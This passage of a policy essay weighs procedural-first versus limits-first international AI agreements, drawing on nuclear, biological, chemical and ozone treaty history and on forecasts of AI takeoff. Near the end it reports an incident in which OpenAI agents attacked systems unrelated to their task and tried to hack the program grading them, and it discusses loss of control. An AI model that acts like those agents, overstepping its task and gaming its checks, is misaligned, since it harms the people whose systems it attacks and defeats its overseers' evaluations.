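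The negotiations had stalled over inspections. Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes at a distance, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect the banned tests with its own equipment, so the treaty needed no inspectors and hardly any procedure.

The parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty promised in its preamble to keep seeking an end to all nuclear tests. But most nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground, where the treaty still allowed them. Governments adopted a comprehensive ban in 1996, but it has still not come into force. Starting with a partial limit, like starting with procedure, does not guarantee a full limit later.

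The closest precedent for the US-China AI incident channel is a pact of 30 September 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. On 26 May 1972 they signed the SALT I agreements, which restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The warning pact came before the limits, as defenders of procedural-first agreements would hope, but both came out of talks that had opened in November 1969 to discuss limits. Negotiators therefore did not have to persuade anyone to put limits on the agenda after the warning pact was signed.

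SALT I was possible partly because the two arsenals had become roughly equal and partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. The governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and created a standing commission to deal with complaints, so they set procedure and limits at the same time. But the limits left a large gap because they covered launchers and not warheads, and both countries responded by putting several warheads on each missile.

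### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme. After signing, it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose laboratories worked on weapons, and the programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

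Many states were willing to accept the Biological Weapons Convention without verification because they thought they were giving up little. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and many military planners doubted that the weapons were useful. The Soviet leadership evidently disagreed, and the convention gave other countries no way to find out.

Governments have tried for decades to add the procedure missing from the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many members have not sent them. Talks on an inspection protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The convention still has no inspectors. When negotiators leave procedure for later, it can therefore take as long to agree on as limits.

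The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took more than a decade to negotiate but combined a ban with inspections from the start. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Inspections do not stop every violation, and investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. But the Syrian government could not hide this the way the Soviet Union had hidden its biological weapons programme.

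A ban on frontier training that nobody could check would be open to the same kind of cheating. Countries that obeyed it might unknowingly fall behind a rival that did not. This is a good argument for reporting and inspections but not for postponing the limit, since the chemical weapons negotiators included both in one treaty.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also been discussing a substantive limit on autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and attack targets without human intervention, though such a limit would have little to do with frontier models. The discussions began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

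The latest chance to agree on a mandate for negotiations came at the review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed talks on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States objected. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

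Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the concessions supporters made during the last night. They first asked for a protocol, then accepted an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a draft still proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the account of the outcome agrees with the news reports.

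A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but also a glass half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

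These talks fit better than any of the older cases with the claim that a first agreement tends to become a ceiling. After twelve years, the parties have not agreed on a limit, or even on whether they are trying to write one. ThePrint reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had said earlier in the year that consensus was difficult even on non-binding elements. But there is no sign that the talks made Russia or the United States less willing to accept a limit, since both opposed new binding rules anyway.

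The talks may have delayed the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. When members of the same convention could agree only on weak rules for landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, and they signed a full ban in December 1997. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could have done the same years ago, but they had a reason to stay in the consensus forum, which includes the main military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and several European countries have recently left it because of the threat from Russia.

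### What happened to the Seoul thresholds

The international AI summits have a shorter record, but they concern frontier AI directly. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative signed a statement that discussed thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Its examples included models that could help terrorists make biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. China did not sign the statement.

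In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a commitment by 27 nations, but the ministers had not promised to agree on any threshold or to stop a model that crossed one. The planned step was procedural but important, because a limit that depends on dangerous capabilities needs a definition of them.

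The statement that governments issued in Paris in February 2025 contained no thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft a few days before, had already pointed out that they were missing. MLex saw an earlier draft that promised to monitor progress on the voluntary commitments from previous summits. The final text only noted those commitments (AI Action Summit, 2025). According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, 58 countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused.

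Participants at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not return to the subject either. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists several projects for sharing AI tools, skills and research, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The United States, Britain, China and Russia endorsed it, along with 86 other countries. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Leading AI companies endorsed two separate voluntary commitments, according to Fortune (2026).

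Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the number of participating countries more than tripled, while the work on severe risks disappeared. Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme would predict roughly this, but politics explains at least as much. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit with a much more hostile view of AI regulation, and the French organisers had other priorities. Their summit chief, Anne Bouverot, had called catastrophic AI risks "science fiction", according to Transformer.

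Some of the work on thresholds continued inside companies. Several had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the leading developers now define for themselves which capabilities require extra safeguards. A government could use those definitions to set a limit, but for now each company can change its own.

### Why counting cases doesn't settle the question

States tend to choose weak designs for the problems they disagree on most. Sorting treaties by how they began and counting how many ended up with working limits would therefore mix the effect of the design with the effect of the disagreement. The same problem weakened the test by Downs, Danish and Barsoom.

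Political scientists call a problem benign when states want much the same outcome, and malign when their interests conflict. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* reviews twenty years of research that uses this distinction. One study it covers explains how quickly the European Community's members met their ozone targets by treating ozone as a benign problem for the Community.

An invented example shows how much states' choice of design could distort a count of treaties. Suppose states face 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones, and tend to start with limits on the easy ones and with procedure on the hard ones. Whichever way they start, they end up with a working limit on 80% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones.

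| | Begin with a limit | Begin with procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy problems** | 40, of which 32 get a working limit | 10, of which 8 do |
| **Hard problems** | 10, of which 1 does | 40, of which 4 do |
| **All problems** | 33 of 50 (66%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

By construction, starting with procedure makes no difference here, but someone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that it causes most agreements to fail.

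The record is also distorted in favour of procedure, because historians write far more about the Montreal Protocol than about conventions whose members met for thirty years and then stopped. A list of treaties omits many failed attempts to start with a limit, because such attempts can end without a treaty. The Baruch Plan was one of these, and it is famous mainly because nuclear weapons were so important.

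A more informative test is whether the negotiators of a limit used anything from the procedural stage. The negotiators of the 1994 sulphur protocol used the monitoring data, and Kyoto's negotiators used the emissions inventories. The test ban negotiators used nothing from the hotline. Such evidence can show that procedure helped, but it can't rule out that governments would have gathered the same data while negotiating a limit.

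### A synthesis of 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) tests more broadly whether treaties achieve their aims, by bringing together the quantitative studies. Steven Hoffman, who led the work for ten years, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

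Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties in other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, mostly did not. The team also compared features of treaty design and found that only enforcement seemed able to make treaties in those other fields more effective. They found no comparable benefit from transparency mechanisms, such as duties to report.

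The transparency result is evidence against the idea that reports alone will restrain AI developers. It is weaker evidence against the view that reports prepare the way for limits, because the studies measured whether treaties achieved their stated aims, not whether they led to stronger treaties. Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that successful treaties work mainly by changing norms rather than through long legal processes, a view close to that of Chayes and Chayes.

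The results also count against critics who want a limit as soon as possible. Most of the treaties in the sample were binding, and many contained substantive duties, yet they usually failed. A compute cap without penalties would belong to the group that did poorly.

The selection problem also applies to the enforcement result. States accept penalties more readily when they expect to comply, so treaties with enforcement may succeed because their members were already willing to comply. Trade agreements are also unusually easy to enforce, because countries can retaliate with tariffs. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers only that enforcement could make treaties more effective. That seems about right, and the Montreal Protocol's trade measures are an encouraging example.

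### When escalation has happened

States have usually moved from procedure to limits once the countries responsible for much of the problem wanted limits. The United States came to want them on CFCs, as both superpowers did on missiles. West Germany's change of mind made a sulphur protocol possible, although Britain never signed it. How hard it was to give something up also mattered.

| | From procedure to limit | Position of the main states | Cost of accepting the limit |
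|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | 2.5 years (1985–87) | United States in favour, European Community came round | Low, with substitutes expected in about five years |
| **Sulphur in Europe** | 6 years (1979–85) | West Germany in favour, Britain opposed | Moderate, and many members were cutting anyway |
| **Greenhouse gases** | 5 years (1992–97) | EU in favour, United States and China never accepted caps | High in the 1990s |
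| **Nuclear missiles** | 9 years (1963–72) | Both superpowers in favour | Low, since both kept their arsenals and could add warheads |
| **Autonomous weapons** | No limit after 12 years | United States and Russia opposed | High for armies that expect an advantage |

Frightening events often came before governments changed their minds about binding limits. The ozone hole, the dying German forests and the Cuban missile crisis all made a distant danger seem close. None of them caused irreversible damage on a large scale, so governments had time to respond. Supporters of a procedural start on AI are counting on a similar warning, but MIRI's drafters doubt it will come in time.

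Setting a date for the next step also helped, though only when the main states were fairly willing. States met both the Vienna conference's 1987 target and the Berlin Mandate's 1997 target for adopting a protocol, but the US Senate still would not accept the second one, Kyoto. Without strong pressure, even framework conventions that lead to protocols can take a long time to do so. Members of the World Health Organization adopted the tobacco convention in 2003, and its first protocol, on illicit trade, followed in 2012 and came into force in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

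Finally, members need some way to deal with states that stay outside. Ozone negotiators used access to markets. AI negotiators could use access to advanced chips, because the companies that make the chips and the chipmaking machines are concentrated in a few countries. Most of those countries are American allies, however, so a chip embargo could pressure China but would be very hard to use against the United States.

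## How much time AI progress leaves for escalation

The clock claim, that limits on AI would come too late even if every government eventually accepted them, rests on a comparison. One side is the time that escalation takes, which has four parts:

Time to escalate = recognising the danger + negotiating a limit + ratifying it + putting it into practice

The objection also depends on how much time is left before developers can build systems that nobody should build unchecked. If escalation takes longer than that, binding limits will come too late, as the critics argue.

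Past treaties give a fair idea of how long it takes to escalate from procedures to binding limits. How much time is left depends on forecasts of AI progress, which differ by years, and on which systems count as dangerous. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, including one that could do much of the work of AI research. Someone who fears only superintelligence would set the deadline later, which leaves more time for escalation.

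### How long treaties take

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, examined 61 environmental treaties that European countries joined between 1972 and 1992. On average, a treaty bound a country 4.2 years after its adoption. Treaties on exchanging information took 3.7 years and treaties restricting commerce and industry took 4.1, a surprisingly small difference given how much less the first kind requires of governments. Treaties on the atmosphere took only 2.5 years, perhaps because they got more attention from the press and campaigners. The averages exclude the worst failures, the treaties that never took effect.

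A treaty can come into force before most countries have joined it. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, includes 21 agreements mainly on subjects other than intellectual property. These took a median of 1.9 years to come into force. The average was 3.4 years because a few treaties were very slow.

Governments must first negotiate the agreement, which has taken about 28 months on average for regional trade agreements. Adding KEI's median of about 22 months brings the total to just over four years, not counting the time needed to put the rules into practice. Putting a time limit on the agreement might shorten the negotiation. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that negotiators took twice as long over agreements with no end date as over temporary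 or otherwise short-term ones. But governments then have to agree on the binding limits again when they expire, as they did with Kyoto's caps.

Three precedents show what these figures could mean for AI. For ozone and climate, the total runs from the adoption of each framework convention until its first protocol came into force. For missiles, it runs from the start of the US-Soviet talks in November 1969 until the SALT I agreements came into force in October 1972.

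| | Time taken | If 1 year remains | If 3 years remain | If 10 years remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile limits** | 35 months | 23 months late | 1 month to spare | 85 months to spare |
| **Ozone** | 45 months | 33 months late | 9 months late | 75 months to spare |
| **Climate (Kyoto)** | 153 months | 141 months late | 117 months late | 33 months late |

The totals leave out two of the four parts, the time taken to recognize the problem and the time taken to put the limits into practice. They therefore understate the full delay, which favors defenders of procedure. Chemists had warned about CFCs eleven years before the ozone convention. The first restriction on CFCs applied from July 1989, six months after the ozone protocol came into force, and Kyoto's first caps applied almost three years after that protocol came into force.

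The missile talks had the most similar membership, because a limit on frontier AI depends mainly on two countries. They suggest that three years could be barely enough. But those talks were about limits from the first day, and both governments wanted a deal.

### What 45 months could mean for AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to an analysis it published in September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise by roughly 52 points over the 45 months that the ozone treaties took.

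Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 20 to 30 minutes, while the best current models often finish tasks that would take a day or more. If governments signed an AI convention now and kept to the ozone timetable, the best models would improve by more than another 44 points before the first limit took effect.

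That assumes the trend continues, which it may not. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted in August 2026 that a leading AI company's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points the index rose. At that rate, another 52 points would multiply revenue by about 3,000, to more than the output of the world economy. Either the index will rise more slowly or revenue will grow less for each point.

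Delay would also make a limit harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that if algorithms keep improving, inspectors would have to cut the treaty's monitoring threshold of 16 H100 chips to a third every year to keep the same assurance. After 45 months, the threshold would be about a quarter of one H100, roughly the power of a good gaming computer. A limit that inspectors could verify today might be nearly impossible to verify by the time it took effect, even if nobody had yet built anything dangerous.

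### Evidence that little time is left

Models' scores on difficult tests have risen very quickly. In March 2026, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve, the best models scored below 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard version and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70%. Astra reached 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

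The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured a similar jump in hacking ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. A real company would be harder to attack, because the network had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Even so, this progress took eight months, which is less time than most countries need to ratify a treaty.

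Forecasters have generally underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. He found that professional forecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

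The boldest forecasters, however, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In its August review, the group estimated that AI had since advanced at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That is still very fast, but it shows that assuming the shortest timetable can also be wrong.

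The most direct claim about acceleration comes from Amodei (2026), who runs one of the leading companies. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. He considered this recursive self-improvement one of two reasons to slow down. The other was a security incident in which AI agents attacked computers nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

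Amodei has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but he also has interests of his own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. A claim that the company's technology is improving faster than ever could also attract investors. The disaster Amodei described would come sooner than any treaty in the table. It would be terrible but mostly reparable, unlike the permanent loss of control that makes the critics' argument so strong.

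### Evidence that more time is left

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Capability had risen at a steady rate on the company's internal measure, and the company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

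On 29 November, however, The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless something changed within weeks or "major" meant something modest. The October report is more detailed, and it shows that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up the company's progress.

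A shortage of computing power could also slow AI progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms have historically depended on more computing power. AI researchers, human or artificial, need chips to run experiments as well as to train models, and companies may run short of electricity or money before they run short of ideas. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than extra computing power, but still thought computing power might be the most important resource for AI research.

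In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. The later steps go only as fast as organisations, laws and habits change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions a similar argument by sceptics, that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production.

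This argument is strong on jobs and economic growth but weaker on loss of control, which can happen before customers adopt a system. The agents that alarmed Amodei did their damage before any customer had adopted them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a capable system does not automatically gain power over the world, and that ordinary safeguards such as access controls can do much to limit that power. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient and improve the evidence about AI to policies that restrict its development. If they are right, the clock claim fails because there may be no point after which a limit is useless.

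### What the takeoff models predict

The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed model of how fast AI could improve once it does its own research. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the next stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. After that it no longer needs human researchers, and the pace of progress depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

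In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), going from an automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%, with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%, after he allowed for factors the model omits, mainly that AI could also speed up chip design and production.

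Small changes in the assumptions can change the forecast a great deal. The step takes about a year with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. When Lifland changed one setting, the speed at which AI improves its research taste, the step took 1.75 years, according to a later post by the AI Futures Project. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the model because another assumption could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the date, from companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

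METR's model uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and more cautious assumptions. It predicts that AI will do over 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. The *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder as of April. They moved these dates slightly earlier in August. Combining the dates with their takeoff estimates gives a rough idea of the time left for escalation.

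| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Months from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kokotajlo** | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 18 |
| **Kokotajlo** | Superintelligence | About mid-2029 | 30 |
| **Lifland** | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 42 |
| **Lifland** | Superintelligence | Mid-2031 to mid-2033 | 54–78 |
| **METR** | Over 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 | About 72 |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, even a treaty that moved as fast as the missile limits would come five months after superintelligence. Lifland's forecast leaves time for a treaty as fast as the ozone agreement before superintelligence, but not before the automated coder. A treaty at Kyoto's pace would be years late in every case. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts assume AI advances as fast as technically possible, so regulation, a war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment would leave more time.

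In other recent work, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI research would keep speeding up without any extra chips or people if each additional point on the Epoch index made it at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the gain at about 9% a point, based on how much faster engineers say AI makes them, and this figure has been rising. Even at 9%, progress could be very fast, since an ordinary year's 14-point rise in the index would more than triple the productivity of AI research.

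Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the problem in two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it gets out of each chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the AI researchers end up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. A self-sustaining explosion therefore needs both of these returns to be above 1:

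Efficiency returns = λη / β

Capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much of any extra research effort turns into progress instead of duplicated work. η measures how quickly AI becomes more efficient as the technology improves, and μ measures how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks with that improvement. σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

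Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges of uncertainty extend below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, including none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing measurements of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so companies could settle much of the disagreement by publishing better data. The model doesn't estimate when an explosion would start and leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the chance of a short takeoff.

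Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasizes the length of each round of improvement, in which one AI helps build its successor. If every round took three months, a year would contain only four rounds, however big each improvement was. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not become almost vertical unless the rounds kept getting shorter. The AI Futures Project similarly changed its model in August to account for training time, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

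That helps governments less than it might seem. Ord warns that bigger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from moderately powerful systems, which is how officials would normally recognise a danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the related possibility that AI research speeds up inside companies before outsiders notice any effect. Governments might then spend most of a takeoff recognising the danger, which is the first of the four parts. A duty to report on work inside AI companies could shorten that part considerably, which is a good argument for starting with procedure, but the agreements governments have reached so far contain no such duty.

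### Whether a shock would speed up diplomacy

Averages from calm periods may be misleading, because governments sometimes act much faster after a disaster. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The first came into force a month later and the second in February 1987.

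Neither treaty restricted reactors. States did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident. That convention consists mostly of general safety principles and a duty to submit reports for other members to review. It says that a country should close an old plant that it cannot make safe, but lets the government consider its energy needs when deciding how soon. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until December 2000.

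The accident therefore greatly sped up agreement on procedures but had almost no such effect on limits. This fits the critics' view that frightened governments sign whatever demands least of them. But the lack of warning was part of the disaster, so a duty to notify was also a sensible response.

In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It came into force in October. They could move quickly because five years of talks had shown their governments exactly where they disagreed. A shock may help governments finish a limit that negotiators have already worked out, but without a draft it is more likely to produce a procedural measure such as a hotline.

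The AI incidents of 2026 have so far had an effect more like Chernobyl's, though much smaller. In the most serious one, which Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. METR published an investigation in August. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by mid-September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had backed Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development but had not helped work out the details. Later that month the United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents.

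The channel came out of trade talks that were already under way, and neither government has said that the incidents led to it, though the timing is suggestive. It is also much less than the two binding treaties that followed Chernobyl. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create the UN's AI panel and Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that recent events had given governments more political impetus. He did not expect them to change anything material at the UN in the short run, because governments cannot review the two bodies until 2027 or 2028. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, thought international action might be achievable on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, which is again a duty to notify.

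These incidents are a weak test, though. As Amodei observed, people can easily dismiss the worst of them because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. A disaster that killed thousands might push governments much further. Critics would say that waiting for one is a terrible plan, and that an AI capable of causing it might leave governments unable to respond.

### Limits face the same deadline

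An agreement that starts with limits also takes time. Somebody has to draft MIRI's treaty, persuade the United States and China to ratify it, and find the clusters it covers. None of the precedents in the first table suggests that this could be done in a year. A very short takeoff would therefore defeat both approaches, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer starting with limits.

Suppose a treaty takes 35 months from the start of talks to entry into force, as the missile limits did. A procedural treaty followed by a treaty on limits would then take 70 months.

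| Time left | Limits first (35 months) | Procedure, then limits (70 months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Under 35 months** | Too late | Too late |
| **35 to 70 months** | In time | Too late |
| **Over 70 months** | In time | In time |

The order matters only in the middle row, where there is time for one treaty but not two. This case is important because it includes most of Lifland's range for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's forecast falls in the top row, and METR's date, at about 72 months, barely falls in the bottom row.

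The example favours the critics in two ways. It assumes that governments wait for the first treaty to come into force before starting on the second, but they could negotiate both at once, or handle the procedure through a non-binding arrangement such as the US-China channel, which needs no ratification. It also assumes that talks on limits would succeed at the first attempt, although the Baruch Plan and the first talks on CFCs both failed. The speed of AI progress is a very good reason not to negotiate the two treaties one after another, but a much weaker reason to oppose reporting and inspections, which a limit would need anyway.

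Governments could also gain time by slowing AI at home while they negotiate. In rough outline, Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access to AI companies as employees have, which Anthropic has promised to allow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come third, though Amodei says the steps need not follow strictly in that order. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023.

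Rivals would keep working in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses two estimates from the AI Futures Project. Takeoff, the period from the automated coder to an AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, would last about 18 months at full speed, and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped. The leader could therefore stretch takeoff to around 30 months without falling behind. If the automated coder arrived in mid-2028, negotiators would have until the end of 2030, or 48 months from now, which is slightly longer than the ozone treaties took. If the American lead were only around six months, as MIRI estimates, they would have 42 months.

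Thirty months may not be enough for safety research. In Gan's example, the regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month. Researchers would need at least 17 months to learn enough to do that, even if the company gave all its computing power to safety work. Nobody knows how productive such research is. If it is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short under any rule, and the leading country would have to let the risk rise, give up its lead or persuade its rival to slow down too.

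## Agreements that fix the move to limits in advance

A government can accept that AI agreements will begin with procedure and still want to settle at the start how they will move to limits. Several proposals do this by setting either a deadline for adopting a limit or a trigger, which is a condition agreed in advance that brings a limit into force without a new negotiation. States would do the slow work of drafting and ratifying before anyone had recognised a specific danger, and would only have to put the limit into practice afterwards.

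### Protocols with deadlines

Most framework conventions leave open which protocols will follow. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas suggest that a framework convention on AI should list protocols that its members must negotiate, "perhaps even within set time periods". Members would start with this agenda and could add topics later.

Where states already agree, Villalobos and Maas would put detailed duties and a way to check compliance in the convention itself rather than leave them to protocols. They think the convention could include some red lines, such as a ban on highly advanced systems that can make long-range plans. If states refused full inspections, the convention could set up a basic system for checking compliance that members could extend later without a protocol. States that ignored the convention's safety standards could lose access to other members' markets.

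The Basel Convention of 1989, on hazardous waste, has this mixed form. It contains detailed rules on shipping waste across borders but left a later protocol to settle who pays for damage. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. An AI convention would probably postpone the limits on frontier models, because the United States and China have not agreed on any.

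Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, describe the nine possible protocols in more detail. Three would share the benefits of AI, four would reduce its risks and two would help humanity make decisions about its future. They set no deadlines but would start with the protocol on public safety, which a core group of states could adopt first. It would sort AI systems into four levels of risk:

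| Risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Negligible** | No common restrictions |
| **Manageable** | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| **Tolerable** | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the system |
| **Unacceptable** | Nobody may develop it until adequate safety measures exist |

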